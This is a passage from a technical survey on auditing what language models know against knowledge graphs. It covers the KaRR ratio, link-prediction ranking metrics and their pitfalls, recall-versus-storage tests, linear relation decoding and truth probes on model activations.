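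P(o | s, r) is the probability that the model produces the object when the prompt contains both the subject and the relation, as in "Shakespeare worked as a". P(o | s) is the object's average probability when the subject stays fixed and the relation varies ("Shakespeare married a"), and P(o | r) is its average probability when the relation stays fixed and the subject varies ("Dante worked as a"). All three probabilities combine many names and wordings, so "Swan of Avon" counts as Shakespeare and "dramatist" as "playwright".

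The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Shakespeare, occupation, playwright | An actor, native language, French |
|---|---|---|
| P(o \| s, r) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P(o \| s) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| P(o \| r) | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| KaRR | √(30 × 100) ≈ 55 | √(15 × 1.2) ≈ 4 |

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22. They chose this threshold so that, for GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the share of 200 sampled facts counted as known would match the share human raters thought it knew. By this standard, Shakespeare's occupation counts as known but the actor's language does not, even though the model gives both answers the same probability.

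A test of the ratio paired subjects with false objects that GPT2-XL tends to produce for the relation. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known by the model. Ordinary LAMA, which checks only the model's top answer, counted 3.8%, so KaRR's advantage over it was small. A looser version of LAMA, which accepts any object among the model's ten best answers, counted 64.3%. KaRR also agreed better with human ratings of what the model knew, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.17 for ordinary LAMA, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

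Applying a fixed threshold to the ratio filters out lucky guesses, but it can also reject firm beliefs that involve a common object. Suppose the model in the second column became certain that the actor's language is French, while the other two probabilities stayed the same. KaRR would be √(50 × 4) ≈ 14, still below 22, so the fact would still count as unknown. An auditor who uses KaRR should therefore look at the plain probability as well. Computing either number requires access to the model's output probabilities, which not every developer provides.

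### From a test set to a whole graph

A model's score on a few thousand chosen facts is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest of a graph. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample of almost four million Wikidata triples for LAMA's 41 relations. Unlike LAMA, which includes only subjects with a Wikipedia page, the sample also includes obscure people, places and products. For each relation, they measured the share of all facts that BERT could supply if 90% of its answers had to be right. To do this, they ranked its answers by confidence and kept as many of the top ones as that standard allowed.

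| Relation | LAMA | Random Wikidata sample |
|---|---|---|
| native language | 68% | 61% |
| producer | 86% | 3% |
| capital | 60% | 1% |
| headquarters | 52% | 4% |

Veseli and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had greatly overstated how well models can complete a knowledge base. Their results support this, but scores fell partly because the object is longer than one token in 47% of the new triples, and BERT could not produce such names in this test.

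Veseli and colleagues also looked at facts that Wikidata lacks. For each of seven relations, people checked 50 of BERT's confident predictions on the web, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many correct facts the model could add to Wikidata.

| Relation | Facts in Wikidata | Predictions rated true or plausible | Facts BERT could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| native language | 0.26 million | 82% | 5.6 million |
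| language spoken | 2.1 million | 82% | 4.5 million |
| citizenship | 4.2 million | 90% | 1.2 million |
| producer | 0.12 million | 22% | 55 |

These estimates are generous, because the raters found evidence for only 48% of the native-language predictions and judged another 34% only plausible. Few of the people had an English Wikipedia page, so BERT had probably inferred their language from their names. For example, it predicted that the native language of Marcus Adams, a Canadian football player, is English. An editor could use such predictions as a list of claims to check. In an audit, they would count as beliefs in the working sense if they are stable, even though they are based on names. An auditor can test whether a belief is based on a name by asking about an invented person with a similar name.

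Even an auditor who only wants to check existing entries can't ask about all of them. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 per leading model to test 2,150 facts thoroughly. At that rate, a million facts would cost more than $230,000. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *KGLens*, therefore choose questions by looking for the model's weak spots. They call each triple an edge, since it connects two entities in the graph, and proceed as follows:

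1. Each edge gets an unknown failure probability θ, described by a Beta(α, β) distribution. At the start α and β are both 1, which makes every value of θ equally likely.
2. A program draws a random θ for each edge from its distribution and asks the model about the edges with the highest draws.
3. A wrong answer adds 1 to that edge's α, and a right answer adds 1 to its β. Neighboring edges receive the same signal, because a model that is wrong about one fact is often wrong about related ones.
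4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The expected value of the failure probability θ is α ÷ (α + β). Leaving neighbors aside, an edge with two wrong answers and no right ones has an expected θ of 3/4, so the program usually returns to it. An untested edge has an expected θ of 1/2, but its draws vary widely, so the program still tries it occasionally. In a simulation on a basketball graph with about 2,700 edges, this method located the hardest edges as accurately as asking about every edge an average of 4.5 times, while using 65% as many requests.

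A search for failures gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right more often than not on 84.8% of the edges they tested in a graph about countries when all questions were yes-or-no, and on 74.1% when half of them could be open questions. But each run covered 60 rounds of 64 edges, or at most 3,840 of the graph's 7,844. The program was likely to pick harder edges than average, so GPT-4 would probably have scored higher on the whole graph. An auditor who wants both to find errors and to estimate how common they are should use a separate random sample for the estimate.

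### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

If this kind of search finds a triple that a model keeps getting wrong, WikiProfile can test whether the model never learned the fact or stored it but can't recall it. This test, by Calderon and colleagues, also supplied the rule for the working definition. It counts a fact as stored if the model usually supplies the missing name after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It then sorts each fact into one of five groups based on this result and the model's answers to the four questions, which are asked without the passage.

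| Stored? | Answered without the passage? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the model probably never learned the fact |
| yes | no, even after reasoning | recall failure |
| yes | only after reasoning | recall that takes extra computation |
| yes | yes, directly | easily available fact |
| no | only after reasoning | inference or an educated guess |

Small models fail mainly because they haven't stored the facts. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. The leading models fail mostly at recall, and even with reasoning they could not recall 11% to 12% of the facts. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts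 from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

These recall rates count a fact only if the model answers correctly in both directions. The working definition of belief needs only forward questions, and on those GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. The test for storage is also imperfect, because a passage can help a model guess the missing name, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude names that were easy to guess. Other researchers look for unrecalled facts in a model's activations instead.

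Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons between questions worded close to the source text and more natural ones, and surprisingly found no significant difference. By contrast, the smaller version of BERT, an older model, lost about 80% of its accuracy on capitals when Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of" with a phrase about the seat of government. An overall comparison can still miss individual facts on which a model changes its answer. But with strong models, an auditor will probably learn more by changing the format of a question than by paraphrasing it.

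A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and chat, and how they do this also affects its recall of facts. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In one test, they asked for the areas of 100 lakes and other places, sampled several answers for each, and marked the most common one correct if it was within 5% of the true value. With the same prompts, the base model got 88% right and the instruction-tuned model 58%. The base model gave a correct answer at least once for 95% of the places, compared with 69% for the instruction-tuned model.

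Khalil and Mourad suggest that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned. The results would look the same if it had kept the facts but could no longer retrieve them from such prompts, and only a test for storage like the one in WikiProfile could distinguish these two explanations. Tuning did not lower the scores of all four models they compared on a broader set of questions about six relations. On a scale from 0 to 1, two models' scores fell by 0.085 each, a third's fell by 0.016, and the fourth's did not fall. Wu and colleagues also found lower scores in almost all the tuned models they tested.

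An auditor should normally test the tuned version, because that is what people use. If the base version is also available, comparing the two can show whether the model could give a missing answer before tuning.

### What a wrong answer shows

A wrong answer on its own shows only that the model's output didn't match the graph for one prompt and one setting. It doesn't show that the model lacks the fact or believes something else. KGLens counts a refusal to answer as a failure, even though a model that declines to say where a basketball player was born has expressed no false belief about the birthplace. GPT-3.5 refused so often that it scored below much older models on some basketball questions.

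To find out what lies behind a wrong answer, the auditor has to ask again under different conditions.

| What happens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model names a different wrong object each time | it is guessing |
| It gives the right object after reasoning, or after reading the source passage | it has the fact but failed to recall it |
| It names the same wrong object for an invented subject | the answer comes from the relation or from the type of name |
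| It names an object that is also correct | the question has several right answers |
| It names the same wrong object across wordings and formats | it has a false belief, or the graph is wrong |

Only the last pattern meets the working definition of a belief that conflicts with the graph. It can also occur when the correct answer is that no object exists. Nearly 20% of the questions in Khalil and Mourad's main test were like this, such as one asking for the city where Barack Obama died. Their usual safeguard was to take many samples and keep only the answers that recurred, but the model sometimes repeatedly named the same city for someone who was still alive. They caught some of these errors by first asking whether the person was alive or dead, and left the answer blank if all 16 samples said the person was alive. An auditor who asks only about triples in the graph would never ask such questions,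 because the graph has no place-of-death triple for a living person.

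## Scoring ranked answers with the measures of link prediction

In one question, Khalil and Mourad ask for the city where Barack Obama died. A model that answers freely can reply that he is alive, but a model that has to rank every city will put one of them first. Such ranking tests predate LAMA. They come from link prediction, the task of completing a triple whose subject or object is missing, and researchers first applied them to programs that used no text.

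### From scores to ranks

In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, gave the test what became its usual form. Their program, TransE, learned only from the triples in a graph. It represents each entity and each relation as a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the vectors until the subject's plus the relation's lands close to the object's for the triples it trains on. The closer an entity lies to that sum, the better its score as the missing object. The test has four steps:

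1. Take a triple that the program did not train on, such as (France, capital, Paris), and hide the object.
2. Put every entity in the graph in the empty place, one at a time, and score the result.
3. Sort the entities by score and note the rank of the right one.
4. Repeat the procedure with the subject hidden.

Their main dataset, FB15k, is a sample of Freebase, a large general knowledge graph that has since closed. It has 14,951 entities and 59,071 test triples, so one full test requires almost 1.8 billion scores.

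A researcher can apply the same test to a language model by scoring each entity on the probability the model assigns to its name. *MLMLM* (2020) does this with a model trained to fill in missing words. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues point out that entity linking becomes a challenge with models that write out an answer instead.

Three measures turn the ranks r₁ to r<sub>n</sub> of the right answers to n questions into one number:

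Mean rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

Mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

Hits@k = number of right answers ranked k or better ÷ n

A lower mean rank is better, but a single right answer at rank 10,000 can raise it sharply. Mean reciprocal rank runs from just above 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving a right answer from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to that question's score, while moving it from 11 to 10 adds less than 0.01. Hits@k ignores everything below rank k.

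The rankings in this example are invented.

| Question | Model's ranking | Right answer in the test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (France, capital, ?) | Paris, … | Paris | 1 |
| (Natalie Portman, language spoken, ?) | English, Spanish, Italian, French, … | French | 4 |
| (Alan Turing, place of death, ?) | nine other places, Wilmslow, … | Wilmslow | 10 |

The mean rank is 5, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.45. Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is 1.

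The rank of 4 for French in the second question is unfair to the model, because two of the three answers above it are also right. Wikidata lists English and Spanish among the languages that Portman, an actress, speaks. Bordes and colleagues called ranks like this one "raw" and proposed a "filtered" setting, which first removes every other answer that the dataset lists as true. This leaves only Italian above French, so the rank of French becomes 2 and the mean reciprocal rank rises to (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.53.

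Filtering improved TransE's mean rank on FB15k from 243 to 125 and its Hits@10 from 34.9% to 47.1%. Almost half of the entities ranked above the expected answer were therefore also correct. The filter can't remove true answers that are missing from the graph, so these still push the expected answer down the ranking.

### Questions with several right answers

LAMA accepts only one object as correct, so it can mark true answers wrong, as it did with Kenya's diplomatic relations. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks English and Indonesian according to Wikidata. If the object in the test triple is English, a model that answers Indonesian gets no credit.

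Their benchmark, KAMEL, gathers all of Wikidata's objects for a subject and relation into one answer set and compares the model's list with it. Wikidata has five languages for Portman: English, Spanish, French, Hebrew and Japanese. A model that lists English, Spanish, French and Italian gets three of its four answers right, for a precision of 75%, and finds three of the five languages, for a recall of 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

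F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 67%. KAMEL also accepts Wikidata's alternative names, so "USA" counts as "United States of America".

OPT-13b, a Meta model from 2022, reached an average F1 of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, its KAMEL score was 24.0%. Questions with more than one answer explain little of this drop, since they make up only about 9% of KAMEL. KAMEL also includes long names and obscure entities, such as small municipalities and the places they border.

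The models did poorly on questions with several answers, scoring a little over 5% on those with two answers and between 1% and 5% on those with more. Kalo and Fichtel think their prompts partly caused the low scores, because each prompt began with randomly picked examples, most of which had a single answer. A model that followed this pattern would stop after one answer. An auditor who wants complete lists should include some in the prompt's examples.

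Filtered ranking handles the Obama problem differently. It tests English and Indonesian separately, removing the other from the ranking each time. If a model ranks English, Indonesian and French in that order, both right answers get rank 1. But this doesn't test whether the model can tell that the right answers end after Indonesian. The model could give French almost the same probability as Indonesian and still get a perfect score.

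### High scores for the wrong reasons

FB15k's training data gives away many of the test answers. Freebase stored facts in pairs, one for each direction, and the random split often divided a pair between the training and test data. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that 70% of the test triples had their reverse in the training data. Toutanova and Chen had noticed the problem in 2015 and built a repaired version, FB15k-237, which keeps only one relation from each pair of reverse relations.

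To see how much the leak mattered, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a program that only looks for reversed relations. The table compares its Hits@10 with that of their neural network, ConvE. It also includes Akrami and colleagues' results for TransE and a later program, ComplEx.

| Program | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule only | 66.0% | 1.4% |
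| ConvE | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| ComplEx | 83.2% | 42.3% |
| TransE | 62.4% | 47.5% |

The leak changed the programs' ranking as well as their scores. ComplEx beat TransE by 21 percentage points on the leaky data but lost to it by 5 on the repaired version.

Akrami and colleagues also found relations that hold between every suitable subject and every suitable object. For example, every team in a professional sports league has the same set of positions, so a program gets credit for predicting that a football team has a quarterback. On nine such relations, a simple rule reached 98.3% Hits@10, slightly more than TransE. These questions barely test what a language model knows about particular teams, just as LAMA's questions about Antarctic islands barely test its knowledge of geography.

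An auditor doesn't normally train the model on the graph, but reversed triples can still leak through the prompt. If the example facts at the top include (Joan, child, Peter), the model can copy the answer when asked who Peter's mother is.

Tied scores also misled researchers. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) describes a test triple in FB15k-237 for which a neural network gave 8,520 wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right one. The evaluation code placed the right answer ahead of everything it tied with, so a program that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect result. When Sun and colleagues put the right answer at a random place among its ties, the mean reciprocal rank of the network CapsE fell from a published 0.523 to 0.150. ConvE, which hardly ever produced ties, stayed at about 0.32.

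Ties are unlikely when a researcher ranks names by a language model's exact probabilities, and *MLMLM* reports no problem with them. But if an auditor can see only a chat model's text and asks it to rate each candidate from 1 to 10, ties are likely. Dozens of candidates may get a 1, and the auditor should break such ties at random.

The number of candidates also affects the rank. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) mentions a benchmark that ranks the right answer among 1,001 candidates, although its graph has about 80 million entities. If one entity in a thousand scores higher than the right answer, the right answer would rank around 80,000th in the full graph, but typically near 2nd in a random sample of 1,001.

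Hoyt and colleagues correct for this by comparing a score with what a random order would achieve:

Adjusted mean reciprocal rank = (observed − expected by chance) ÷ (1 − expected by chance)

With N candidates, random ranking gives an average score of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ÷ N. If each question in the worked example had only ten candidates, that would be 0.29, and correcting for chance would lower the raw score of 0.45 to 0.22. With a thousand candidates, the chance score is less than 0.01 and the correction hardly changes the result. Hits@10 would be useless with ten candidates, because every answer is in the top ten. The correction assumes that all ranks are equally likely by chance, so it doesn't account for candidates that are easy to rule out, such as a film among possible birthplaces.

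Popular entities may also distort the result. Hoyt and colleagues warn that entities with very many links could dominate an average, but they leave measuring this to later work. KAMEL gives some idea of the effect. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses and all the racehorses are Thoroughbreds. Always giving a relation's most frequent answer would score 9.7% on KAMEL as a whole, more than half of OPT-13b's score.

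A few relations can also dominate the average score. In the YAGO3-10 dataset, two nearly identical relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", make up more than 63% of the test triples. Akrami and colleagues found that one program had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the rest. An auditor can avoid most of this by scoring each relation separately before averaging, as KAMEL does, and by reporting results for well-known and obscure entities separately.

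### Did the model infer the link or remember it?

Researchers designed link prediction to find facts missing from a graph by inferring new links from existing ones. But a language model may predict a missing link correctly because the fact was in its training data. Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, tried to separate inference from memorization by changing the text in a graph without changing its pattern of links.

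| Condition | Entity names | Descriptions of the entities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | real | real |
| Virtual world | swapped among entities | edited to use the swapped names |
| Anonymized entities | random strings | edited to use the random strings |
| Inconsistent descriptions | real or swapped | no longer fit the entity's links |
| Fully anonymized | real or random strings | random strings |

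In some versions they also altered the names of relations. They trained four methods based on language models on these graphs, starting from either a model pretrained on ordinary text or random weights. TransE ignores names and descriptions, so its score is the same in every condition.

Sakai and colleagues found that pre-training helped all four methods when the text was left unchanged. Scores fell when the entities were renamed. When they changed both names and descriptions, the randomly initialized versions did as well as the pre-trained ones or better. In one method that generates its answers as text, only the version that started from random weights learned the renamed graph. Renaming the relations made little difference.

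A method can learn a lot from the links alone. On WN18RR, a dataset of word meanings, one method ranked the right answer in the top ten for 42.6% of questions even with all the text replaced by random strings.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that language models acquire some ability to infer links during pre-training, but that most of their advantage comes from the text about entities and relations. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. They suggest that the pre-trained models' remaining advantage in the renamed worlds reflects skill at reading the descriptions. About 15% of the descriptions in WN18RR contain the answer, and most people wouldn't call finding it there inferring a link.

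Sakai and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama2-13B and Vicuna-13B, without training them on the altered graphs. Each model had ten tries at picking the right entity from 100 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Both did well with real names and much worse with altered ones. Sakai and colleagues read this as evidence that the models rely on stored knowledge. That is plausible for the real names, but the results with altered names add little evidence, because the models had no information about which name now stood for which entity. Sakai and colleagues note that the models could not be expected to beat chance in that condition.

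An audit looks for facts the model has stored, so answering from memory is legitimate. The auditor should therefore avoid training the model on the graph first and should leave out descriptions that might contain the answer. The auditor can then swap the names as a control. If the model still ranks the "right" answers just as well, it is taking them from the prompt.

### Ranking first is not the same as believing

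In triple classification, a task related to link prediction, a program decides whether a given triple is true. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) describes a version in which a triple counts as true if its score exceeds a threshold for its relation. Researchers set each threshold using separate triples they already know to be true or false. The standard test sets contain as many false triples as true ones, according to *A survey of embedding models of entities and relationships* (2017).

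Programs appear to do well at this task when the false triples come from random swaps, which tend to produce absurdities such as a country whose capital is an actress. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) cites a dataset by Safavi and Koutra with harder false triples, labeled by people. Results on that dataset suggest that the task is far from solved.

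The clearest comparison for language models comes from Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*. They had BERT-large rank possible objects for seven relations that often have several, and then tried different rules for deciding which objects to accept. When they asked which countries border a given country, BERT's top answer was a real neighbor 84.9% of the time. Producing the full list of neighbors was much harder:

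| Rule for accepting answers | F1 for bordering countries |
|---|---|
| Best possible cutoff for each list | 72.8% |
| All answers above a probability threshold | 55.4% |
| The same number of top answers for every country | 54.2% |
| Ask BERT whether each answer is correct | 3.6% |

Even the best cutoff leaves errors, because BERT ranked some neighbors too low or never produced them. Using a probability threshold loses about 17 more points, because BERT's probabilities were not comparable enough from one country to the next for a single threshold to work well. In the last row, BERT accepted almost every candidate because it gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". BERT never learned to answer yes-or-no questions, and current chat models should do far better. Still, the result shows that a good ranking doesn't guarantee sensible judgments about the same triples.

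A ranking also throws away information that an auditor needs. Here are invented probabilities from three models for the capital of Uganda.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala (right) | 90% | 12% | 4% |
| Entebbe (wrong) | 3% | 11% | 90% |
| Rank of Kampala | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hit@10 | yes | yes | yes |

Model A strongly favors the right answer and Model B is close to guessing, but every ranking measure gives them the same score. Model C appears to have a firm false belief, which an audit is supposed to find, but Hits@10 counts it as a success. Probabilities can always be converted to ranks, but the conversion cannot be reversed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Gene-Disease Association Prediction* (2025) converts them to compare classifiers with ranking programs.

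An auditor therefore needs a threshold below which an answer doesn't count as a commitment. The working definition already sets one by requiring the same object in more than half of the answers to every wording. It also allows for several right answers, because English and Indonesian can each appear in most of a model's answers about Obama. If the pattern holds across wordings, Model A has a true belief about Uganda's capital, Model C has a false one and Model B has none.

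The auditor can use calibration to judge how far to trust such commitments. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is 90% sure of Entebbe is committed to that answer even if it is poorly calibrated. The auditor should check calibration separately for each relation, on facts with known answers. If a model's confident answers are right 95% of the time for capitals but 60% of the time for birthplaces, an overall score would hide where the false beliefs are.

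The model also has to be able to abstain. If the prompt allows "I don't know" and "there is no such place" as answers, a model with no belief about a question doesn't have to give a guess that could be mistaken for one. The auditor can then report both how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right.

An auditor can still use ranked lists to decide which questions to ask again, such as those where the right answer ranks second or a wrong answer has most of the probability, as Entebbe does in Model C.

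## Reading factual beliefs from a model's internal activations

Repeated questioning can establish that a model falsely believes Entebbe is the capital of Uganda, but it may not show whether the model has also stored the right answer, Kampala. An auditor who can run the model on their own machines can look for Kampala in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector of several thousand numbers for every token and passes an updated vector to the next layer.

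The two main ways to get facts out of these vectors are linear relation decoding, which predicts the object from a subject and a relation, and truth probes, which classify a whole sentence as true or false.

### Decoding an object from its subject

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the vector at "Davis" already contains information about the musician, including his instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a simple formula leads from this vector to the answer:

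o ≈ β W<sub>r</sub> s + b<sub>r</sub>

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the late-layer vector from which the model picks its next token. The matrix W<sub>r</sub> and the vector b<sub>r</sub> depend on the relation r but are the same for every subject. The factor β, about 2 in one model, scales up W<sub>r</sub>, which alone underestimates how much o changes from subject to subject.

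Fitting the formula takes only eight triples of the relation:

1. The researcher writes each triple as a prompt that stops before the object, with the other seven facts in front as examples.
2. A program runs the model on each prompt and records s<sub>i</sub> and o<sub>i</sub>.
3. It computes the Jacobian J<sub>i</sub>, a matrix showing how much each number in o<sub>i</sub> would change if each number in s<sub>i</sub> changed slightly.
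4. It averages over the eight prompts: W<sub>r</sub> = mean of J<sub>i</sub>, and b<sub>r</sub> = mean of (o<sub>i</sub> − J<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>).

The graph's objects appear only in the example facts, and the formula isn't trained to produce them. The formula is therefore less likely to learn facts from the graph that the model doesn't have.

The researcher tests the formula on new subjects. Its faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which it gives the same first token as the model. Faithfulness measures agreement with the model rather than with the graph, so a faithful formula should also reproduce the model's false beliefs. Hernandez and colleagues didn't show this, because they tested only facts that the model got right.

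They tried 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model's answer for most subjects. For companies' chief executives, none of the linear methods they tried matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Failing to read a fact from a model's activations with these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

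The gap between relations is just as wide in a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B. The researchers could largely predict such differences without using the relation. They gave the model the prompt "[subject] is known for", used a similar linear method to see which words the subject's vector made likely, and recorded how high the correct answer for the relation ranked. Across 28 relations, this rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74.

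Their explanation is that a fact is easy to decode if the model strongly associates the object with the subject, whatever the question. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. Capitals are an exception because they were easy to decode despite being mentioned only 29% of the time. If the explanation is right, the method will tend to work best on facts the model would mention anyway, which limits its use for finding hidden ones.

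Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. When the model was asked where 91 people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A formula that always gives "University" would match the model in those 54 cases without identifying a single institution.

Entity linking is also a problem inside the model. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on that subject. An auditor who decoded an occupation from this vector could be reading a fact about the firm rather than the actor.

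### One formula, several relations

A formula fitted on one relation may also work on others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. Several mismatched pairs scored above 70%. For example, the formula for the gender associated with an occupation partly worked on university degrees, and vice versa. Christ and colleagues concluded that the formulas extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than distinct relations.

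Rohweder and colleagues found something similar for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. One version of their formula for capitals got 12 of the 22 right, and it still got 12 right when they replaced the part that depends on the country, βW<sub>r</sub>s, with the corresponding part of the formula for largest cities. That part seems to contribute something like "cities of this country", while the constant part selects the capital.

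If an auditor decodes "Italy" as a person's citizenship, the person may only have been born there or have some other connection with the country. The auditor should test the formula on people born in one country who are citizens of another. If it keeps returning the country of birth, it isn't decoding citizenship.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why linear decoding works. In small transformers trained on random facts, each subject's vector was roughly a sum of its attributes, one for each relation. The rest of the network selected the attribute for the queried relation. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. The older GPTKB entry that lists Turing's fiancée as his spouse looks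 like an error of this kind, though nobody has shown that large models make such errors for the same reason.

They also trained linear maps on full-sized models, using the correct objects as targets. On facts the models had learned, taken from a dataset that matches Wikipedia text with Wikidata, the maps ranked the correct first token highest 53% to 55% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would score 14% to 18%. Some of the maps' success may come from guessing. The maps for people reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 at the best layer, but they still reached 0.44 on the model's input vectors, which contain only the last piece of the name, before the model has retrieved any information about the person.

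Recall is spread across a model's layers, so facts don't each become readable at one known place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced her activations in some layers with those of Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, recalling a fact took about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. In more than 80% of cases they found a second set of layers that also worked, although the model may not use it under normal conditions.

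The subject's vector at the end of the main path wasn't always enough either. Keeping only that vector and replacing everything before it made the models fail on 44.5% and 56% of the facts, because information had already passed from earlier layers to later words. An auditor should therefore try several layers and positions before concluding that a fact isn't there.

### Reading past a false prompt

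Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to look for correct facts in GPT-J's activations when its answers were false. They wrote 11,891 prompts about facts that GPT-J would normally get right and added misleading text to each one, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking it to complete the same sentence. GPT-J's top answer was then correct only 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, such as England, gave the correct answer 54% of the time and had it among its top three 71% of the time.

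This is good evidence that the bait changed the output but left much of the stored fact intact. The same explanation is plausible for Gemma's answers after the false claim about New York. But an auditor could have recovered the same facts more easily by removing the bait, since the researchers had selected facts that GPT-J could state.

### Training a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations on a sentence and estimates whether the sentence is true. A graph can supply almost unlimited training data:

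1. A program turns triples into sentences, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and labels them true.
2. It swaps the objects among triples of the same relation to make false sentences, such as "The city of Surat is located in Jamaica".
3. The model reads each sentence, and the program records the vector h at the last token in a chosen layer.
4. The program finds the weights w and constant c for which the formula below best fits the labels.

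P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + c)</sup>)

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. This kind of probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other.

Swapping objects to make false statements works well for relations in which each subject has only one correct object. With diplomatic relations, the statement will often still be true after the swap, so the program would wrongly label it false. Drawing the swapped objects from the same relation keeps the probe from succeeding just by learning that India appears only in true sentences.

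Another problem is that the labels record what the graph contains, whereas an auditor wants to know what the model believes. If the model believes that Entebbe is the capital of Uganda, a probe that tracked its beliefs perfectly would classify that sentence as true and be scored as wrong, because the graph labels it false. An auditor can reduce this problem by training the probe only on facts that the model reliably gets right when asked, then applying it to the disputed ones.

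### Truth or something that usually goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann object, in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), that a probe which separates true sentences from false ones may be tracking some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. True sentences from a knowledge graph also tend to be widely repeated and to contain names that often appear together. A probe that had learned either property would do very well on the sentences about cities but would label the false sentence "Alan Turing was married to Joan Clarke" as true.

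Adding negations separates truth from association:

| Sentence | True? | Do the names go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is located in India | yes | yes |
| Surat is not located in India | no | yes |
| Surat is located in Jamaica | no | no |
| Surat is not located in Jamaica | yes | no |

A probe that tracks only association gets two of these four right. The early probes that failed on negated sentences did about as badly. Including negations in the training data removes this shortcut, but any finite set of sentences will have other properties that fit the labels, and an auditor can only rule them out one at a time.

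Later work is more encouraging about the probes themselves. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. In large models, the probes separated true from false sentences well. Probes trained on varied data also found a consistent direction for truth across subjects, which an auditor would need for new topics. Coherence was only moderate. Probes on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did particularly well.

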